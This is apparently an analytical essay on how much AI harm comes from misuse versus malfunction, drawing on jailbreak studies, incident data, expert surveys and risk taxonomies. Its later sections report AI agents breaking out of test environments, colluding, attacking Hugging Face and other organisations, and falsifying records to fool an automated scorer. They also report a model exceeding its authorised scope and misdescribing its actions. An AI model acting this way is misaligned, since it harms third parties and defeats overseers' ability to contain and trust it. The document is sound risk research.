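Newer AI models do not always make fewer errors. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reported that o3 made false claims on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. The model's tendency to guess had grown as its developers improved its reasoning, without any attacker being involved.

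Other tests don't show the trend because the list of models changes. The software company Vectara runs a hallucination leaderboard that measures how often a model adds false information to a summary. The best models had error rates of 1.3–2.9% in one year and 1.8–5.4% the next, but Stanford HAI warns that the two sets contain different models. A fair comparison would run old and new models on the same documents.

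### Safeguards against misuse

By one measure, safeguards have improved faster than either cars or factual accuracy. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how much work its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Defeating the safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase.

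The institute had still found such a technique for every system it had tested. Other people can also reuse a technique once an expert finds it. If 1,000 people each used it once before the company noticed, the seven hours would come to about 25 seconds per use. The comparison also covers a field in which developers have worked especially hard, so it does not mean that the same models became 40 times better at refusing to write a scam email, which is much closer to the misuse that dominates the incident records.

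In 2025 Anthropic tested filters that check what users send to its Claude model and what the model answers. In automated tests, the filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to break them in a challenge with eight levels. Over several days, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. The filters held for much longer than 10 minutes, but determined members of the public still broke them within a week.

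Attackers keep improving too. In February 2026, researchers at the UK institute reported the first fully automated attack to defeat these filters, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The attack set off many warnings before it succeeded, so a company that monitors accounts over time could still catch the attacker. Unlike most attackers on the internet, this one takes a risk with each failed attempt, as long as somebody is monitoring the account and a banned user cannot simply open another.

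*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of adaptation by attackers. It covers 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced.

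The original papers were not necessarily dishonest, but they mostly tested their defences against attacks that already existed, which doesn't show whether the defences would stop new ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources, whereas a real criminal may have less time, less skill and no knowledge of the defence. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a capable attacker can do than of how often real attacks succeed.

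Stanford HAI reports the same contrast on AILuminate, a standard safety test. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against deliberate attempts to get past its safeguards. Qi and colleagues argue that we should judge a safeguard separately for each kind of user. A safeguard that fails against attackers can still prevent a lot of accidental harm.

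### Harm per unit of use

Recorded AI incidents have grown more slowly than AI use. ChatGPT went from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, an increase of 167%, while incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55% between 2024 and 2025. If ChatGPT is a fair measure of AI use, incidents per user fell by about 42% (1.55 ÷ 2.67 ≈ 0.58). The OECD (2025) makes a similar adjustment on its incident monitor's website by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Both adjustments are crude. The press can cover only so many stories, so reported incidents could lag behind use even if harm per user stayed the same.

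The comparison between misuse and malfunction needs less information. Let M be the harm from misuse, F the harm from malfunction and U the amount of use. Then

$$\frac{M/U}{F/U} = \frac{M}{F}$$

and U cancels out. If misuse is a growing share of the total, it must be falling more slowly per unit of use than malfunction, or rising faster, however much use has grown. Suppose, for illustration, that the deliberate share rose from 40% to 50% while total incidents rose 55%. Deliberate incidents would have risen 94% and accidental ones 29%. With 167% more use, deliberate incidents per user would have fallen by 27% and accidental ones by 52%.

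The rising share of intentional incidents in the MIT tracker is therefore evidence that recorded misuse has been harder to reduce than recorded malfunction. But the formula assumes that both kinds of harm come from the same use, and they mostly don't. Before 2023, the systems that appeared most often in the database were driverless cars, facial recognition and content-moderation software. Since then, incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered all three combined, according to Booth. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reports. Misuse would have grown quickly after those tools appeared even if every safeguard had worked as well as before, because people had something new to misuse.

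There is also little evidence that attackers had to adapt to cause the deliberate harms. Most of the scams in Atherton's list use a celebrity's face or a relative's voice, and many of the tools that make these fakes have few safeguards. The jailbreak studies show that attackers can adapt to get around a safeguard, but a fraudster using a free voice-cloning program doesn't face one. The attacker claim is about defences that stop working, but much of the recorded misuse may come from a lack of defences.

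To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster would need yearly figures like those of the British banks. For AI, they would cover the number of harmful requests, the share that safeguards blocked and the harm that resulted from the rest. No AI company publishes such figures. The available evidence shows that misuse has grown as a share of recorded incidents and that expert attackers still get past safeguards in tests, but not whether the risk of misuse per use is rising or falling.

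## How much of the harm expected from AI is misuse?

About half of the AI incidents on record are deliberate, but misuse could be a much larger or smaller share of future harm, because a few rare events may do more damage than all the others together. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size, so a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people has the same expected harm as 1,000 accidents a year that are certain to happen and kill one person each.

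### Rare events and the record

Suppose that malfunctions cause 1,000 units of harm every year, and that each year there is also a 1% chance of a deliberate attack that causes 100,000. Misuse is then half of the expected harm, but no ten-year record would show that share. There is a 90% chance that the record would contain only malfunctions. If it contained one attack, misuse would make up 91% of the recorded harm (100,000 of 110,000 units).

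The true share also depends heavily on the probability of the attack.

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected loss from misuse per year | Misuse as a share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 91% |

A forecaster cannot tell from a few years of experience which row applies. Even if the chance of an attack were 10% a year, four years would pass without one about 66% of the time. The arithmetic is the same if the rare event is a malfunction, so it does not favour either cause.

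*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies this kind of calculation to a real threat, using historical cases and expert estimates. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion, more than 100 times the AI-related fraud that the FBI recorded in 2025. The figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). In most years there would be no such epidemic, so the record of incidents would not change.

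### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed a larger group about the same threat. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, gained particular abilities.

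| What the experts assumed | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No particular change | 0.3% |
| LLMs gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same abilities, plus safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | about 0.4% |

AI therefore adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, and the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of that. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the minimum, AI would add 1,200 expected deaths a year without the safeguards and about 100 with them. The bioterrorism study's estimate is ten times higher than 1,200, mainly because it assumes a much larger epidemic.

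The experts were more hopeful about safeguards than the jailbreak tests would suggest. But they assumed the safeguards were in place and forecast only one year, so their answers do not show how long the protection would last. Screening DNA orders also does not depend on a chatbot refusing a request. It resembles an airport checkpoint, as long as attackers cannot find a supplier who doesn't screen.

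This study covers only one kind of disaster, so it cannot show what share of the harm expected from AI would come from misuse. Its figure for epidemics may also include accidents, since people cause laboratory leaks too.

### Surveys that separate causes

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) was an early attempt to divide AI catastrophes by cause. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and estimated how likely each of several explanations was.

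Three of the explanations involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many systems learn to seek influence and later turn out to be uncontrollable. In the third, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose their say over the future. The other two named explanations were a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

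The median respondent gave the three wrong-goal explanations a total of 50%. Each of the five named explanations had a median between 10% and 12.5%, so war and misuse together come to roughly 20% to 25%, though the sum of two medians can differ from the median of the sum. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%.

The respondents disagreed widely. For each explanation, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 89% of respondents gave at least two explanations 10% or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues describe the results as indications of what people find plausible, and acknowledge that the explanations overlap. The survey is six years old and did not include ordinary malfunctions as a separate cause.

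Larger surveys often don't cover what would cause the harm. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question did not distinguish between harm from criminals, armies and uncontrolled machines.

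Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to comparing misuse with malfunction. They surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries online, in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

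MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the project, asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was "to occur from" the risk over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts did this first "assuming Business as Usual", which meant no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

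| Risk | Main cause | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Mixed | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Institutions | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Loss of control | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Competition | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information given inadvertently | Malfunction | 12.8% | 5–10% |

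Misuse scores higher than malfunction here, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, at 15.1–27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 8.9–18.1% for false information. Different people also rated different risks, with 84 experts rating weapons and cyberattacks and 125 rating misalignment. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

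The percentages cannot be turned into shares of expected harm. Experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask them for the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, and they warn against inferring it because the risks are probably correlated. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

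The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different amounts of harm. The bioterrorism study values a death at about $8 million ($100 billion ÷ 12,000), so a million deaths would be a loss of about $8 trillion, roughly 80 times the financial threshold. An expert thinking of cybercrime and one thinking of a pandemic could therefore give the same answer while having in mind losses that differ by a factor of 80. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

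None of these surveys divides expected harm between misuse and malfunction, but the Delphi study gives some evidence about which is harder to reduce. Its experts estimated that practical measures would lower the chance of catastrophe by 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and by 47% for misalignment. If they had expected attackers to wear down the new defences within five years, they should have predicted a much smaller reduction for weapons and cyberattacks.

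### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread use across society. It says that the groups overlap and that including a risk does not mean it is likely.

Its evidence on misuse is strongest for crimes such as fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. These are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Criminals and state-linked groups also use AI in cyberattacks, though it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Some developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make such a weapon, but nobody knows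 how much practical difficulties would hold a novice back.

There is strong evidence that AI systems malfunction by inventing facts, writing faulty code and giving misleading advice. The review judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control, though some of those abilities were improving. For both misuse and malfunctions, the evidence is strongest for frequent, limited harm and weakest for the rare events that could cause most of the total harm.

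*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, and describes substantial actual harm from misuse. It cites a warning by international experts that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Misuse is therefore the better-documented risk, though not necessarily the larger one.

### The case for misuse

Misuse does not require AI to behave in new ways, because some people already want to do serious harm and many of them lack only the skill. If 1,000 people can start an epidemic, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1%. If AI raises the number of capable people to 10,000 and each is still as likely to start one, the chance rises to nearly 10%.

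Peter Slattery, one of the Delphi study's researchers, makes a similar argument about hacking. He told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that AI is improving especially fast at coding and hacking, and that most modern infrastructure depends on software. People who could not hack before can now do some hacking, and existing hackers can work faster.

This case is weaker if lack of skill is not what stops most attackers. Someone who knows how to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid being caught. The epidemic forecasts also suggest that safeguards could remove most of the additional risk. But one serious failure would be enough to make misuse the largest cause of harm, and attackers can keep looking for one.

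### The case for loss of control

The argument for worrying about loss of control rests mainly on how much harm it could do. CeSIA's *X-Risk Scenarios*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, reports that Google DeepMind's alignment team considers a misaligned, power-seeking AI the most likely source of existential risk. The reasoning is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system more capable than people could seek it even if nobody had given it that aim. People who misuse AI still face opposition from others with similar tools, but a sufficiently capable system might prevent anyone from correcting it.

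Loss of control of AI would cause more expected deaths than the 12,000 a year in the bioterrorism study if it had more than about a one in 700,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. Most researchers who take the scenario seriously would put the chance far higher. Counting future generations would lower the threshold.

But nobody can measure a probability that small, so the result depends on whether a forecaster accepts a guess. The same argument applies to misuse, since a war or an engineered pandemic could in principle kill everyone. The researchers most convinced of the danger have often chosen to work on it, which may mean they understand it better or started out more worried.

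Ordinary error could also cause a disaster, even if no AI has a misaligned goal. The research group AI Impacts includes in its collection of arguments about AI risk cataclysmic accidents, in which people use a powerful technology by mistake. This kind of malfunction is the closest to aviation accidents, and experience should help with it, provided someone survives the first accident and can learn from it.

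### The case for competition and institutions

Some of the largest harms might involve no attacker and no faulty machine. AI Impacts describes how competition can produce results that every competitor dislikes, because whatever behaviour survives competition spreads. For example, companies might replace workers or release systems early because a cautious company would lose customers. Each system could work as its owner intended while people as a whole lost income or political influence.

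The Delphi results give this view some support. Under practical measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm, but fell to 9% for misalignment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for such problems, which may need competition policy or labour protections. Saeri and colleagues add that much of people's influence depends on governments and companies needing their labour and consent. If AI removes the need for both, strikes and votes may have less effect.

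Competition is hard to list alongside misuse because it often causes harm through misuse. Slattery calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose criminals use a rushed AI model to cause 100 units of harm, and 60 of those units would not have happened if its developer had taken more time. Removing misuse would prevent all 100 units and removing competition would prevent 60, so the two shares add up to 160%. A forecaster can estimate how much harm would disappear without competition or without misuse, but the two estimates are not parts of one total.

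### How much the classification changes the share

Even without competition, the share of harm attributed to misuse depends on how a forecaster classifies loss of control. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, counts a takeover by a misaligned AI as an accident and uses "misuse" only for catastrophes that come from human decisions. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on the safety of advanced AI, treats the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment.

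Using the Delphi percentages as weights can show how much this matters. Misuse gets 21.0 (weapons and cyberattacks), malfunction gets 12.8 (false information) and loss of control gets 17 (misalignment). The weights add up to 50.8.

| How the forecaster counts loss of control | Misuse and attack | Malfunction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an accident | 41% | 59% | – |
| As an attack | 75% | 25% | – |
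| Separately | 41% | 25% | 33% |

The same judgements give a deliberate share of either 41% or 75%. Leaving out loss of control and comparing misuse only with malfunction gives 62% for misuse (21.0 ÷ 33.8). These figures exclude dangerous capabilities because that category mixes causes. Counting all of it as misuse would raise the 41% to 59%.

These weights treat every catastrophe as equally large. The more damage loss of control would do relative to the others, the more the result depends on whether it is counted as an accident or an attack. If it did ten times as much damage as the others, its weight would be 170 instead of 17. Misuse would then be 10% of the total if loss of control were counted as an accident, and misuse and attack together would be 94% if it were counted as an attack.

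The evidence does not support a numerical range for misuse's share of all expected harm. A range of 10% to 94% is too wide to be useful, and even its ends depend on an invented size ratio. A forecaster can defend a number for a narrower question, such as how much AI adds to the risk of a human-caused epidemic, which experts estimated at 1.2 percentage points in 2028 without safeguards. An estimate of misuse's total share would depend mostly on the probability and size of a loss of control, which has never happened, and more records of fraud or chatbot errors would do little to narrow the estimate.

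## Is an AI that acts against its operators an accident or an adversary?

The share of expected harm that comes from misuse depends heavily on whether a forecaster counts loss of control as an accident or an attack. An event in July 2026 shows why that is hard to decide. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so it was an accident if an accident is harm that nobody intended. But unlike an engine fault, the agents had spent days looking for ways past the barriers around them.

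### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match highly skilled people at most non-physical work. They group risks by the measures that would reduce them, and in particular by who, if anyone, is working against the developer.

| Kind of risk | What happens | Main driver |
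|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

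Where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce AI mistakes as effectively as it reduces human ones, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan. This is close to the claim that accidents become rarer with experience. Their evidence is that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe". For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and recommend that developers try to train a system that does what they intend, but also restrict its access and monitor it as they would an employee they did not trust.

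The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the AI knew. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" very broadly, so that it includes acting on an instinctive bias instilled by training or on a belief that the developers are wrong about what is harmful. An AI can therefore count as an adversary without malice. They add that the four areas do not cover everything and can overlap, as when a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

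### Does AI need the habits of security engineering?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, argued that it does in two invented conversations between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Amber doubts that security needs to be a separate subject from good programming. Coral replies that it takes a particular way of thinking, which has an easier half and a harder one. The easier half, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. People who can do only this tend to overestimate their safety. The harder half is designing a system whose security depends on as few assumptions as possible, because nobody can imagine every attack.

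The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, applies this to any very new system under "potentially adverse optimization pressures", which need not come from a person. A process that optimizes a system's score tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that raise it, so it will tend to find any that do so by getting around a rule, as an attacker would. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by chance once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions. A very new system also has no established best practice.

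The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is not analogous to computer security. Security engineers always have opponents, but a model in training would become a hostile mind hunting for flaws only if training made it one. Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict things might look for ways to make the world easier to predict. Pope answers that a system can predict things without wanting to, just as people see without organising their lives around seeing as well as possible. He also thinks that human values are less complex than Yudkowsky supposes and that current training methods can teach them.

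Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that he derives the need for security thinking from other claims rather than assuming it. The main ones are that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and avoid interference, and that an imperfectly written rule will fail under a strong enough search. The comparison with computer security then depends on those claims, which Pope also disputes.

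A more modest reply is that a system can search for flaws without being hostile. It may look for a way round a barrier just to finish its task. Pope was writing in March 2023, when language models mostly answered questions and rarely worked on a task for days, so both sides had to argue largely from theory about what a persistent system would do when blocked.

### Three tests for an opponent

Bacteria wear out drugs without intending anything, so motive is a poor guide to whether repairs will last. Three questions about behaviour are more useful:

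- Does the system search for failures, so that it finds rare flaws far more often than ordinary use would?
- Does it respond to a fix by looking for another way through?
- Does what it learns persist into later versions?

An AI system that searches for a way around its safeguards but stops once a repair blocks it is no worse than an accident that one repair prevents. A system that tries again but remembers nothing from earlier attempts is harder to handle, but engineers can still test each new barrier against it before relying on that barrier, so their repairs accumulate. If one version passes on what it learned to the next, repairs can stop working as fast as engineers make them. A Red Queen race then becomes possible, in which engineers must keep making repairs just to maintain the same level of safety.

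Incidents can continue because newer models are more capable, even if they inherit no knowledge of the barrier from earlier ones. If a barrier has ten gaps that the current model can find, and engineers close each one after its first use, none are left after ten incidents. But if every new model can find ten more that its predecessor could not, incidents continue. A run of incidents across versions is therefore weak evidence that learning persists from one version to the next, unless the newer models were no more capable.

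### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

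Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained control of parts of the company's systems and copied four private collections of code.

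Early accounts said that the agents wanted the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had looked for them in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted an employee there who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues revised this a month later, reporting that the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

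Neither account describes any wish to harm Hugging Face. But the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Whenever Wijk and colleagues found a stated reason for this, it was to fool the automated scorer, never people. However, written reasoning may omit some of a model's motives, and the researchers had to use AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

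The agents were clearly searching for failures. OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible because of errors in the test. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents given more time to think were also more likely to join these discussions. The agents therefore searched most often when a task had no honest solution, or none that a model could find.

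The agents also found a new route soon after a fix. In late June, agents in an earlier run broke into one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way to exchange messages and began to bypass the controls on internet access. The timing is consistent with an adversary that responds to fixes. But many of these agents were newly started, and may have treated the repaired barrier like any other obstacle, unaware of the repair.

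The evidence on persistence is less certain. An agent's memory ended with its run, but the messages remained, so later agents could start from what earlier ones had discovered. OpenAI also trained the research model while agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages. It found that training had sometimes rewarded behaviour of this general kind, which then became more common. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so no outsider has confirmed OpenAI's finding. The evidence also shows learning carrying over from training into a test, but not yet from one released model to the next.

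In other ways the attack resembled an industrial accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This gives some support to Pope's view, since a mind set on attacking would presumably be harder to redirect.

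### Can training play the part of the attacker?

Training could adapt a model's cheating to the developer's checks even if no model ever planned anything. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and the developer's check catches 90 of them. If training penalises the cheating that is caught and rewards the cheating that is missed, the kinds that the check catches will tend to disappear and the kinds that it misses will spread. The developer will then see almost no cheating, because the check cannot detect the kinds that remain.

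Shah and colleagues are wary of training a model on its monitor's verdicts for a similar reason, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. A developer who keeps some checks out of training can still see what those checks would catch. But this protection also weakens with use. If the developer discards every model that fails a held-back check and trains new ones until one passes, the developer is selecting for models that pass, whether or not they behave well.

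Selection by training is an unusual adversary because the defender controls how it adapts. An AI developer can change the rewards, repair a faulty task or stop training, whereas an airline cannot decide what hijackers learn from a failed attempt. This control helps little, however, if the developer does not know which behaviour the checks are missing.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that in six of those runs, about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. In each run, the model's task was to break into an invented target, and Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no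 internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. In two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

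Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also treats the incidents as a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests, although AI generated at least part of the entry. Anthropic has an interest in this reading, and METR plans to review the incidents independently.

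The three tests mostly support Anthropic. The models searched hard, and one scanned about 9,000 possible targets, but Anthropic had told them to find a way in. The route to the internet was open throughout, so they did not get around a fix, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found the first signs of trouble. The newest model behaved best, though one would expect it to behave worst if bad habits were accumulating from version to version. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

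Under DeepMind's scheme, most of this counts as a mistake, because the models did not realise they were doing harm. The fit is awkward, though, because Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short series of outputs, and these runs involved long chains of decisions. Opus 4.7 also continued after it had worked out that the company was real, which is closer to their definition of misalignment. A better-configured test would have prevented all six runs, but it would not have revealed that one model was willing to continue.

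### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. It was, however, less likely to stop before finishing a task, an improvement reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI finds it difficult to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

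The fault could therefore be a side effect of something OpenAI wanted. In ordinary software, improving one feature often breaks another, and people don't attribute this to an adversary. OpenAI has not yet found the cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether earlier versions were improving. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cyber exercises and found that Astra was worse. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The older GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, on a smaller set of tests. In some runs Astra continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed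 was out of bounds.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The published figures also count only completed attacks, so they can't be used to tell whether a model is more willing to attack or just more skilled. If two models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeded in a sixth of its attempts and the other in three-quarters, their shares of completed attacks would be about 7% and 30%.

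OpenAI says it responded to the July incident by pausing some training for two weeks, tightening its network controls and monitoring, and strengthening its alignment training, before restarting a large training run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had set it up to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, it took 11 days to detect the agents' activity. The incidents were very different in scale, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that detection was improving even though containment was still failing.

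### Accidents, attacks and open cases

| Case | Searched for failures? | Found a way past a fix? | Learning persisted? | Most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, within days | Partly, by OpenAI's account | An attack |
| Anthropic's incidents | Yes, as instructed | No fix to get past | No sign of it | An accident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepped its scope in tests | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |

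The Hugging Face attack comes closest to an adaptive opponent, although a faulty test and ignored warnings helped cause it and its aim was a better score. Fixing the test would remove the impossible tasks but not a model's readiness to look for another way when the next task is too hard.

The next version of GPT-6 should provide more evidence about whether GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour was an accident or adversarial. OpenAI will keep the same base model and reward the correct behaviour in training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The episode will look like a fault that engineers repaired if later versions stay within their scope, including on tests not used in their training, but more like the work of an adversary if they pass the old tests and overstep in some new way.

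Engadget also lists intrusions by OpenAI's agents into Australia's public health insurance system, a German programming forum and a service that distributes software written in Ruby. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what a user wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. These 44 cases do not give a rate without a count of how often agents run, and more people were looking for such incidents after July.

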